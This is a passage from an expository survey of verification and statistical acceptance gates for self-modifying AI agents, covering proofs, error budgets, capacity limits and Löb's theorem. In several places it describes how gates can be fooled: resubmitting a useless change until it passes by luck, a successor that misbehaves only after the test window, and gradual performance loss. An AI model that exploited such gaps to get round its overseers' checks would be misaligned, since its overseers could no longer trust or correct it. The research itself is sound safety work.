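| Annotate a program so that Dafny can verify it | The output is valid Dafny and changes only the annotations | Dafny verifies the result |
| Serve customers using software tools | Every tool call follows the encoded company policy | The agent resolves the customer's request |
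| Turn a word problem into a formula | The formula is well formed | The formula is correct |
| Recover a formula from noisy data | The formula stays within the stated bounds | The formula fits the data |

The annotation task shows that a proof can guarantee little about usefulness. The task's fallback returns the original program unchanged, so an agent that always used it would meet the specification without ever adding an annotation.

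The next table gives the success rate on unseen tasks, with the percentage of violations in brackets. The existing methods are hand-built agents for the Dafny and customer-service tests and, for the word problems, a method that restricts the model's output to a grammar.

| Test | Model alone | Existing method | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 73.7 (8.1) | 86.9 (4.0) | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 (0) |
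| DafnyBench | 68.7 (10.3) | 81.6 (8.2) | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 (0) |
| Customer service, retail | 11.3 (76.3) | 42.2 (0) | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 (0) |
| Customer service, airline | 13.2 (68.4) | 39.4 (0) | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 (0) |
| Word problems | 38.3 (10.6) | 44.7 (2.1) | – | 66.0 (0) |

The full system scored higher than the version without constraints on all four tests that compared them. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that constraints steer the search towards better agents by ruling out bad candidates. But in the customer-service tests, the version without constraints also didn't tell the planner the policy. Some of the gain in those tests may therefore come from giving the planner the rules, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the proofs.

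Some of the tests are also small. Only 38 airline tasks remain after excluding the training tasks and examples, and the full system's advantage over the version without constraints is three tasks. The word-problem test has 47 problems left. Training the model raised correct answers on that test from 25 to 31, and violations stayed at zero.

On the formula-recovery task, the system found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems. One existing method produced formulas that broke the bounds on 22 problems, and another did so on 11 or 12, depending on the amount of noise. The system had no violations, partly because it can return nothing when it can't find a proof.

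The word problems were the only test in which the system retrained a large language model. The Dafny tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose parameters the system couldn't access, and training on the long customer-service conversations would have cost too much. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof covers all parameter values, including untested ones. But there is much less evidence that retraining improves performance under these constraints.

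The guarantee also depends on parts that the system doesn't verify, including the descriptions of the library functions and the tool that translates the finished Dafny program into Python. The specifications can't limit running time or the number of model calls, so an agent that plans routes could be proven to return valid trips but not to answer within an hour. The proofs cover only the agents that the planner writes, and these agents don't control the planner, the verifier or the specification.

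The machine-learning conference ICML lists a later version by Banerjee, Xu and colleagues under a slightly different title. Its abstract describes the same approach and also reports zero violations.

### Deciding what to prove

Chlipala wants AI agents to use proofs both when they revise themselves and when they exchange code. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, he imagines agents copying skills from one another, as bacteria pass on genes. An agent could buy an improvement from a competitor it distrusts, check the proof, and start using the new code immediately. Many agents could then search for improvements in different ways and share the best ones, which he thinks would greatly speed up technological progress.

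Knowing where code comes from is not always enough to make it safe. A new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and added a vulnerability that took effect only in specific circumstances involving bitcoin. Researchers who studied the incident thought conventional program analysis would probably have missed it. A proof could have prevented the attack, but only if users had required proof of the right property. Proof that the package used memory safely would not have helped, but proof that it obeyed a suitable limit on what it could do with users' data might have.

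Chlipala acknowledges that if the specification doesn't match what people want, a valid proof can make them less safe by giving them false confidence. He describes three kinds of specification. *Functional correctness* covers what the program computes, such as the shortest trip. *Isolation* covers which other parts of the system it can affect. *Side-channel security* covers indirect leaks, as when the time a program takes reveals a secret. Functional correctness often takes the most work to specify and prove.

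Nobody can yet write most of the specifications that would be worth proving a large neural network meets. The planner's specification is short because "round trip" and "shorter" have exact mathematical meanings. Honest advice has no comparable definition that covers every possible conversation, and neither does an answer that won't help someone commit a crime. Without such a definition, a proof checker has nothing to check, even with unlimited time and full access to the network's parameters.

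A specification can use a substitute for harmlessness, such as requiring that a second model never flags the answer as harmful. SEVerA's guards could enforce this by checking each candidate answer and returning a fixed refusal if all of them fail. The proof would then show only that the second model doesn't flag the output, and that model might be wrong. The specification also doesn't require useful answers, so a guard that always refused would meet it.

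Retraining also lacks an advantage that Chlipala sees in exchanging code, which is that skills come as separate modules that an agent can inspect and replace without disturbing the rest. Training can spread a new skill across many of a network's parameters and change other behaviour at the same time. A proof that the new skill works would not show that the old ones still do, so the specification would have to cover the old skills too.

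Useful proofs are still possible for some changes to agents built around neural networks. A gate can require a proof that a new harness sends no data outside the company. If someone can state the refund policy precisely, the gate can also require a proof that the harness never issues a refund the policy forbids. Requiring a proof that a retrained model gives better advice isn't yet possible.

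## Accepting changes on statistical evidence

A gate can accept changes without proofs if it tests each one on enough randomly chosen tasks. Under suitable sampling conditions, it can keep the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help below a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. But this guarantee covers only the average score on the kind of task sampled, and maintaining it over many proposed changes makes the gate reject more real improvements.

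### Why repeated testing needs an error budget

Suppose a gate accepts 5 per cent of useless changes by luck. If an agent makes 100 independent useless proposals, the gate accepts five of them on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

The remedy is to set a total error rate $\delta$ for the agent's whole lifetime and give each test a share of it. If test number $k$ accepts a useless change with probability at most $\alpha_k$, the chance of any false acceptance is at most $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots$, however many tests there are. One suitable schedule is

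$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right),$$

which adds up to exactly $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5 per cent, the first test gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent.

The tests need not be independent, so the agent may use all earlier results to choose its next proposal. But each test's chance of error must stay within its own limit, given everything that has already happened. The agent therefore has to fix its proposal before the gate draws the test tasks. A failed test also uses its share of the error budget, because otherwise the agent could resubmit a useless change until it passed by chance.

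### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof that the original Gödel machine requires with such a budget. The agent may change its model, its training procedure or its task code, but not the evaluator, the access to test data, the statistical test or the record of how much of the budget it has used.

The agent screens its ideas on development data and selects a candidate. The system then freezes the candidate and the current version, reserves the next share of the budget, and runs both on fresh random tasks. It installs the candidate only if the results meet the required level of evidence.

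One of their tests works like a series of bets. Let $X_i$ be 1 if only the candidate solves task $i$, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 otherwise. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by $1 + 0.2X_i$ after each task. If the candidate is no better on average, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. For the first test, the stake must reach 40, which takes 21 wins if there are no losses. The gate may check the stake after every task and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold. An ordinary test with a fixed number of tasks doesn't allow this, because repeated checking raises the chance of accepting a candidate by luck.

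Small improvements need a great deal of evidence. For another of their tests, which uses a fixed number of tasks, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain of $\mu$ passes with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the number of tasks $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

About 2,400 tasks are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a gain of ten percentage points on the first proposal, and about 5,000 are enough on the hundredth. For a gain of one point, the numbers are a hundred times larger. More efficient statistical tests can use fewer tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 problems.

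Wu and colleagues measured the loss caused by the error budget in simulations where they knew the true effect of every change. Each run had 40 rounds, and each line of the table shows the average of 2,000 runs. The first rule allows each test a 5 per cent error rate, while the second makes all the tests share a total error rate of 5 per cent.

| Largest available gain | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Improvements accepted per run | Comparisons per run |
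|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Shared budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,737 |

When gains were small, the shared budget missed three-quarters of the improvements that the 5 per cent rule for individual tests accepted. Almost all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect. Only one run in 2,000 under the 5 per cent rule accepted a harmful change, so the budget had little benefit here. The 5 per cent rule also did better than the arithmetic for 100 proposals suggests, partly because a quick screen removed most useless changes before the full test.

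Skipping the full test can let harmful changes through. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues with a program that calculates areas under curves, 76.5 per cent of runs accepted at least one harmful change when the gate used only an eight-task screen. With the full test, none of 2,000 runs did, and the average final score rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the test used about nine times as many comparisons. When the experiment required more accurate answers, the screen alone made no errors and reached the same final score as the full test with less than a third of the comparisons.

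They also tried the method on a real neural network that classifies images. It had been trained at a constant learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. The first proposal was a version trained further at a tenth of that rate. In 25,000 random draws from the test pool, only the new version was correct on 3,941 and only the old one on 954, so the system installed the new version. The second proposal had looked slightly better on development data, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, and the system rejected it. On separate images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent, and the second would have added only 0.04 percentage points. Training took about four hours and each test about half a minute.

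This shows that the procedure can run from start to finish, but two proposals are too few to show how often it makes mistakes over long use. The revised preprint also draws less support from earlier experiments. It treats a 40-round training run as exploratory because the available records don't establish that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate of this kind describes average performance. Suppose the route planner's score is the share of last year's customer requests for which it returns a valid trip within an hour. If a new version passes, it probably does better on requests like those. It could still fail on every list with more than 25 cities if customers rarely send them, whereas a proof of correctness would cover those lists too.

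A new version can also raise the average score while causing rare but disastrous failures. One that handles two more requests in every hundred but deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 requests scores higher and can pass. Testing for deletions separately would help, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a deletion, and no number of random tests can show that the rate is zero.

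The certificate also applies only to the object tested, which in the image experiment is one trained network. It doesn't show that lowering the learning rate would usually help, because training again with different random choices would produce a different network. To certify the training procedure, the tester would have to repeat the training many times.

Testing on the same pool again is valid if each test makes fresh random draws after the agent has fixed its proposal, but the result then applies only to accuracy on that pool. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that repeated use of a fixed set of tests can make later versions depend on it. The agent may steadily improve on the pool without improving on anything else, even if every certificate is valid.

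### SEA

An agent that changes itself also changes the data it will later learn from and be judged on. For instance, a coding agent that starts giving up earlier produces fewer long attempts to learn from. The preprint *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) takes this problem as the starting point for SEA, a larger system that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine.

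SEA freezes the base model. It can change how likely the agent is to pick each strategy from a list of short instructions, and it can edit the harness, including the prompt, tools, memory and step limits. The procedures for deciding on changes are outside the agent.

To judge a harness edit, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It calculates a lower limit $L$ for the average gain that remains valid however often the system checks it. It then subtracts a correction for how far the edit has shifted the distribution of scores, and accepts the edit if

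$$L - \varepsilon\, W \ge -\tau.$$

Here $W$ measures the shift, $\varepsilon$ is an estimate of how sensitive the data are to changes in the agent, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. If $\tau$ is above zero, the gate can accept an edit that makes the agent slightly worse. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 accepted edits could lower performance by up to 20 points, even if every test result was correct. Researchers who study updates to medical software call this gradual loss bio-creep. Comparing each new version with both its predecessor and the original would reveal it.

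SEA's error budget is $\alpha_k = \delta/(Z\,k \ln^2(k+1))$, which shrinks more slowly than the earlier schedule. The constant $Z$ must be about 3.39. Sengupta notes that the more obvious choice of 2 would use 1.69 times the intended budget, breaking the guarantee without any visible sign.

The statistical tools have been proved individually but not in combination. Sengupta leaves open whether the error limit still holds when the agent generates its own proposals and each edit changes the data. The correction depends on a reliable value for $\varepsilon$, which may not be available. SEA may also reject edits indefinitely, although it keeps the best solution to a coding task even if it rejects the harness that produced it.

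With GLM 5.2 as the base model, the system solved 28 of 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24 for a control in which the added mechanisms did nothing. With a GPT model, it solved 34, compared with 29 for the control. These are single runs, and Sengupta left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long. The gains come from other parts of the system, such as having the agent write tests from the bug report, so they are not evidence that the certificates work.

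One small example shows the value of testing a proposed repair. About half of the agent's code edits failed to apply, mostly because the agent was searching for text that an earlier edit had already replaced. The failures had appeared to come from the agent copying the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines, but removing those signs fixed none of 34 failed edits.

### Can a gate stay safe and keep accepting changes?

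The falling error limits raise the question of whether a gate will eventually stop accepting anything. In the preprint Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a good gate has to meet two conditions. If $\delta_n$ is the probability that it accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $t_n$ the probability that it accepts a safe one, then

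$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} t_n = \infty.$$

The first condition is an error budget, and the second requires the gate to go on accepting safe changes without limit.

Scrivens proves that a gate can't meet both if it classifies changes by features on which safe and unsafe ones overlap, and if $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. The overlap ties the two probabilities together:

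$$t_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of overlap. Suppose safe and unsafe changes both produce bell-shaped distributions of test scores, with averages one standard deviation apart. If $\delta_n = 1/n^2$, the inequality holds with $\beta = 3/4$ and $C \approx 4.5$, so $t_n$ is at most $4.5/n^{1.5}$. These limits add up to less than 12. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than 12 on average, however long it ran.

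The budget in the table of simulations falls this fast, but SEA's does not. Scrivens acknowledges that a gate can in principle meet both conditions with a schedule like SEA's, but it would very rarely accept safe changes. With the same bell curves and a total risk of 1, the best possible classifier accepts about 9 of 100 safe proposals and 87 of a million. Scrivens contrasts this with a proof-like verifier that accepts no unsafe changes and half of the safe ones, or 500,000 of a million.

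The proposed verifier relies on a safety margin. Suppose a robot's path stays at least one metre from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios, and changing its parameters by a distance $d$ moves the path by at most $4d$ metres. Any change smaller than 0.25 is safe in those scenarios. In general, if the margin is $m$ and the sensitivity is at most $L$, the verifier can accept every change smaller than $m/L$.

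This verifier is also a yes-or-no rule, so the theorem can't apply to all such rules, though Scrivens sometimes suggests it does. It doesn't apply to the verifier because the verifier checks the parameters themselves, and no set of parameters is both safe and unsafe. The theorem applies when a gate, whether people call it a classifier or a verifier, receives only features that fail to separate safe parameters from unsafe ones.

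The comparison also assumes that the gate's evidence never improves. If the overlap comes from random noise in the tests, the gate can reduce it by repeating them. Averaging 25 independent tests moves the two bell curves five standard deviations apart. The best classifier can then accept about 60 per cent of a million safe changes with the same total risk, which is more than the verifier accepts in Scrivens' example. If $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^2$, the gate must run more tests per proposal to keep accepting a fixed share of safe changes, but the number grows only in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. Repeating tests doesn't help if they miss the relevant difference, such as an action the agent takes only after the tests end.

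Wu and colleagues prove a related result. If there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from each test can favour a real improvement over a useless change, any gate with a finite total error budget accepts only finitely many changes. That number can be extremely large, so the theorem can't be used to predict when progress will stop. Collecting more evidence for later proposals can avoid this cap on accepted changes.

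The test of the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model, also allowed only very small changes to the model. A change counted as safe if perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the accepted region were safe, but the largest increase in perplexity was only about 0.05, so the test covered changes that hardly affected this measure.

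The guarantee depends on $L$, which Scrivens estimated from 100 random directions and multiplied by five for safety. The formula $m/L$ would then allow changes up to a distance of about 97, but the experiment capped the distance at 2.53. Eight of 100 changes beyond the cap were unsafe. If any of them was smaller than 97, the estimate of $L$ was too low for the wider region. Even inside the cap, the 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent. Scrivens also gives guarantees with a proved value of $L$, but only for changes to at most 17,408 parameters, compared with 147,456 in this test.

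The second condition concerns the number of accepted changes, not how much they improve the agent. A verifier of this kind can accept endless small changes without the agent getting much better, because every modified version stays close to the original. For the agent to move further, someone has to verify a new starting point.

### When the agent can learn too many rules

Even a large number of test results can be uninformative if the agent can fit any pattern. In *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (formerly *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*), Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine when a learner that changes its own design can still reliably learn from examples.

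The *VC dimension* of a family of models measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a model for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "answer yes if the number is at least $k$" have a VC dimension of 1. A suitable $k$ can give either answer for a single number, but with two numbers, such as 3 and 5, no $k$ gives yes for 3 and no for 5. If the VC dimension is at least as large as the number of training examples, the family may be able to fit all of them even if the answers came from coin flips. A perfect fit then provides no assurance about new cases.

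Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever distribution they come from, if and only if the set of all models it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. If every version contained a single fixed rule, each would have a VC dimension of 0, but an endless series of versions could include every possible rule.

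An agent can cross this boundary even if it proves that every change raises its utility. Suppose its utility increases with fit to the available data and, slightly, with flexibility. If the agent can always find a more flexible design that fits at least as well, it will keep accepting such designs, and the guarantee will eventually fail. The proofs are correct, but the utility they refer to doesn't measure performance on new cases.

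To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The *capacity gate* accepts only designs whose models all belong to a family with a limited VC dimension, which someone has fixed before seeing the validation data. The *validation gate* requires

$$\text{new validation error} \le \text{old validation error} - (2\varepsilon + \tau),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most by which the validation error can differ from the true error for any model in the family, with high probability, and $\tau$ is the smallest gain worth having. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2 percentage points and $\tau$ is 1. If the old version has a validation error of 20 per cent, the new one needs 15 per cent or less. The old version's true error is then at least 18 per cent and the new one's at most 17, so the change is a real improvement of at least one point.

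This rule doesn't need a separate error budget for each change. The limit $\varepsilon$ holds for every model in the family at once, so the agent can reuse the same validation data many times, though not to choose the family, $\varepsilon$ or $\tau$. The result also assumes that the training and validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the agent can't alter the gates.

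The rule can accept only a finite number of changes. If the true error starts at 20 per cent and the best model in the family has an error of 5 per cent, there can be at most 15 improvements of one point each. The rule therefore fails Scrivens' second condition even if it works perfectly, because eventually no improvement is left to make.

The first version of the paper included numerical experiments. Agents with the two gates accepted a few early changes and then levelled off at a lower error on new data, while agents that kept adding flexibility got worse. The current version omits the experiments and relies on the theorems.

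The rule is hard to apply to large neural networks. Apart from a constant factor, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $K$ is the limit on the VC dimension and $n$ is the number of validation examples. If $K$ is 100, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 percentage points requires about 250,000 examples. For a common type of network with $W$ parameters, the known limit on the VC dimension grows roughly as $W \ln W$. A network with a billion parameters would then require around $5 \times 10^{13}$ examples for the same $\varepsilon$.

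Large networks often do well on new data with far fewer examples than this theory requires, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that crosses their boundary therefore loses this guarantee but may still continue to learn. For an agent with a frozen base model, a reviewer could limit the reachable family much more tightly by allowing only a fixed list of harness settings.

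## What happens when the agent can change its verifier or its goal

An agent that acts only on proofs can't, in general, prove that a successor using the same proof system will act safely. Designers can avoid this problem by preventing the agent from changing the proof checker. An agent that can rewrite its goal has a reason to keep it, but only if the agent judges the change by its present goal, foresees the effects and always picks the best option.

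### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let $T$ be a formal theory, a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Suppose the axioms include basic arithmetic and a program can list them. $T$ is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Numbers can encode proofs, so a statement of arithmetic can express "$T$ is consistent", written $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if $T$ is consistent, it doesn't prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$.

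Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves this statement, it is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. If $T$ proved "if $T$ proves the Riemann hypothesis, it is true", then $T$ would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

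Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in four steps:

1. Suppose $T$ proves that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true.
2. Add "$\varphi$ is false" to the axioms. The enlarged theory then proves that $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$.
3. If $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, adding "$\varphi$ is false" to it can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Since adding "$\varphi$ is false" leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

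The same problem affects many standard models of knowledge, which assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem makes every statement provable, including $0 = 1$. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows this inconsistency in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two replacements that avoid it.

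### Why a proof-based agent can't approve its equal

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same. The paper calls this tiling because the design repeats like tiles.

Suppose an agent takes an action $b$ only after finding a proof in $T$ of $S(b)$, the statement that $b$ deletes none of its users' files. It has designed a successor that searches for proofs faster but follows the same rule. Before installing the successor, it wants to prove that every action the successor takes will be safe. It can reason as follows:

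1. If the successor takes action $b$, it has found a proof of $S(b)$ in $T$, so $\Box S(b)$ is true.
2. To conclude that $b$ is safe, the agent needs $\Box S(b) \to S(b)$.
3. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves $S(b)$.

The agent therefore can't use one general argument to cover every action the successor might take, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*. It would have to prove each action safe separately, which is the work the successor was supposed to do.

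The agent may be unable to prove that its successor will avoid even an action the agent knows is unsafe. Suppose $T$ proves that some action $b$ deletes every file. To show from the successor's rule that it will never take $b$, the agent has to prove that $T$ does not prove $S(b)$. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this would also prove that $T$ is consistent. The designers could block $b$ by name in the successor's code, but that wouldn't help with actions they hadn't thought of.

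Many of the rewrites in earlier sections avoid the obstacle. When the route planner switches to the table method, the agent can prove directly what the new code returns, without relying on any proof that the new code will find later. An agent can also replace its proof checker with a faster one if it proves that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would accept, which is an ordinary theorem about two programs. The obstacle appears when the agent must also conclude that everything the checker accepts is true. The Gödel machine can face this problem, because its proof that a rewrite is useful must also cover later rewrites, which the new version will make based on its own proofs.

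### Using a weaker theory for each successor

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be a consistent theory of arithmetic, and let each later theory add the consistency of the one before:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \mathrm{Con}(T_n).$$

An agent using $T_{100}$ can trust the safety proofs of a successor using $T_{99}$, at least for claims such as "this program never opens a network connection". If such a claim were false, a trace of the program up to the step where it opens the connection would give a proof in $T_{99}$ that the claim is false. If $T_{99}$ also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent, but $T_{100}$ proves that $T_{99}$ is consistent.

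This lets the agent approve 100 successors in a row, but each can prove less than the one before it, and the last can't approve another in this way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes the same loss, in which each successor can prove only some of the statements its predecessor could.

Starting from a much stronger theory doesn't remove the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC, the usual axioms for mathematics, can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. An agent using ZFC could therefore approve a successor that uses only a listed, finite set of them. But that successor faces the same obstacle if it tries to approve another agent that uses the same set.

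A chain with no weakest theory would never run out, but it can make the agent too trusting. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes, and postpones the task if it can prove that a later version will do it. Each version reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a still later version will. It trusts that proof, so it waits. Every version does the same, so none of them presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

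Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied how to avoid both problems. They use the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about a successor that is too capable for the agent to predict in detail. The agent then has to rely on general facts about the successor, such as its goal and how it chooses actions. In one logical model, simple approaches either prevented obviously safe rewrites or allowed endless procrastination. They found only partial solutions. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal proofs, but thought proofs were the best formal model then available for studying the problem.

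### Changing what counts as a proof

Another possible remedy is to also let the agent take action $b$ when it proves that $T$ proves $S(b)$, even if it hasn't found the proof of $S(b)$ itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows why this isn't enough. The agent might prove that either $S(b)$ is true or $T$ proves $S(b)$, without proving which. Either possibility would seem to justify the action, but the agent's rule still doesn't permit it.

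Weaver also considers extending $T$ with a way of describing which statements are true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent extension can let the agent infer every statement from its provability in that extension. The agent may be able to trust its old theory, but it has the same problem with the new one.

A limit on proof length doesn't remove the obstacle either. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Let $\varphi[k]$ be a statement about a number $k$. Suppose $T$ proves that, for all large enough $k$, $\varphi[k]$ is true if it has a proof of length at most $k$. Then, for every large enough $k$, $T$ proves $\varphi[k]$ with a proof of length at most $k$.

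This can be useful when two programs have to decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each reads the other's code and cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. If both are copies of the same program and the limit on proof length is large enough, they cooperate. Here, finding the proof causes the cooperation that the proof predicts. An agent can't rely on this for safety in general, because finding a proof that an action is safe doesn't make the action safe.

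### Trust with less than certainty

An agent could instead accept a successor that is very likely to act well. Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for an agent to reason about its own probabilities without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a different kind of reasoner, which estimates quantities from incomplete arguments. If the reasoner learns that a good argument for a large estimate exists, it might raise its estimate before seeing the argument. The Löbian obstacle doesn't seem to prevent this. But nobody has specified such a reasoner in enough detail to tell whether it could trust itself safely.

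Mistakes can still accumulate over many approvals, so the agent would need something like the error budgets in the previous section.

Hibbard argues that, for actions in the outside world, a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. To prove that an action will work, an agent has to assume initial probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory, and those assumptions are arbitrary. This objection matters less for a claim such as "these two programs return the same answers", which depends on far fewer assumptions about the world.

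Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that choose actions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. They say an agent trusts its future self if it doesn't prefer to modify that future self when given the opportunity. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

The theorems concern *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to before knowing its situation. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without a rewrite. In Demski and colleagues' example, a robot could solder its own circuits, or pretend to solder them while planning to act as if it had. If utility depends only on outward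 behaviour, both policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with self-modification.

This proof avoids the difficult part of trust, because the agent has already chosen every future action. A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, and it may have a reason to change itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It receives \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is 80 per cent likely to choose red the other time, red has an expected value of \$4 and green only \$2. It may therefore choose red both times and get \$5, when coordinating its choices better would have earned \$10.

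Demski and colleagues prove that an agent choosing one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided no such coordination problem arises and several other conditions hold. The proof assumes that each modification changes only one response and doesn't lead to further modifications. The agent need not know which action it will take later, but it must value that action at least as highly as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you choose it.

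They regard the limits on self-modification as severe and expect some to remain even in more realistic theorems, because an agent can't observe all the effects of a permanent change within any finite time. The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent does when it has no preference between keeping its design and changing it, so it doesn't forbid the change in that case.

### Trust for a limited time

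The agent can also limit its trust to what a successor does within a fixed number of steps. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), an updated account of the self-reference work discussed earlier, takes this approach. It describes a theoretical program that contains a simulator and a description of its own code. The program simulates itself for at most $T$ steps (here $T$ is a number, not a theory), evaluates the result and produces a modified version.

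They accept that the agent can't prove its own reasoning sound, and require only approximate trust in the successor over the same $T$ steps. This doesn't require the unlimited self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. But as with the time-limited checks discussed earlier, a successor that misbehaves only after those $T$ steps can still pass.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that sustained self-improvement needs a minimum level of this ability, which they call the introspection threshold. Their theorems describe programs that can recover and edit their complete source, but don't show that such programs keep getting better or that present language models can become one.

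### Adding an axiom that the old theory can't justify

Each theory in the chain can also be stronger than the last. If a theorem prover uses a consistent theory $T$ and then adds the axiom $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, it can prove a statement that it couldn't prove before, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ in $T$.

This gain can affect which programs a gate accepts. Consider a program that examines every possible proof in $T$ and opens a network connection if it finds a proof of $0 = 1$. If $T$ is consistent, the program never opens a connection. A gate that requires a proof of this in $T$ has to reject the program, while a gate that uses $T + \mathrm{Con}(T)$ can accept it. The agent still can't compute anything that a fixed program couldn't, since a fixed program could have used the stronger theory from the start. But it can now prove theorems that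 the old prover would never have proved, however long it ran.

No proof in the old theory can justify this change, or even distinguish it from the opposite change. If $T$ is consistent, adding the false axiom "$T$ is inconsistent" doesn't create a contradiction either. But a prover with that axiom would prove that the program above eventually opens a connection, which it never does. So checking that a new axiom doesn't contradict the old ones isn't enough to justify adding it.

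People can still have a good reason from outside $T$ to add $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. If they believe that all the axioms of $T$ are true, they should also believe that $T$ is consistent, because true statements can't contradict each other. A reviewer who already relies on proofs in $T$ takes little extra risk by accepting $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ as an axiom.

The axiom may state that the old theory is consistent, but not that the new theory, which includes the axiom, is consistent. With the second wording, the new theory would prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. A gate using it could then find a proof for any change.

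### Keeping the checker outside the agent

If people trust a checker and keep it outside the agent, the agent doesn't have to prove that the checker is sound.

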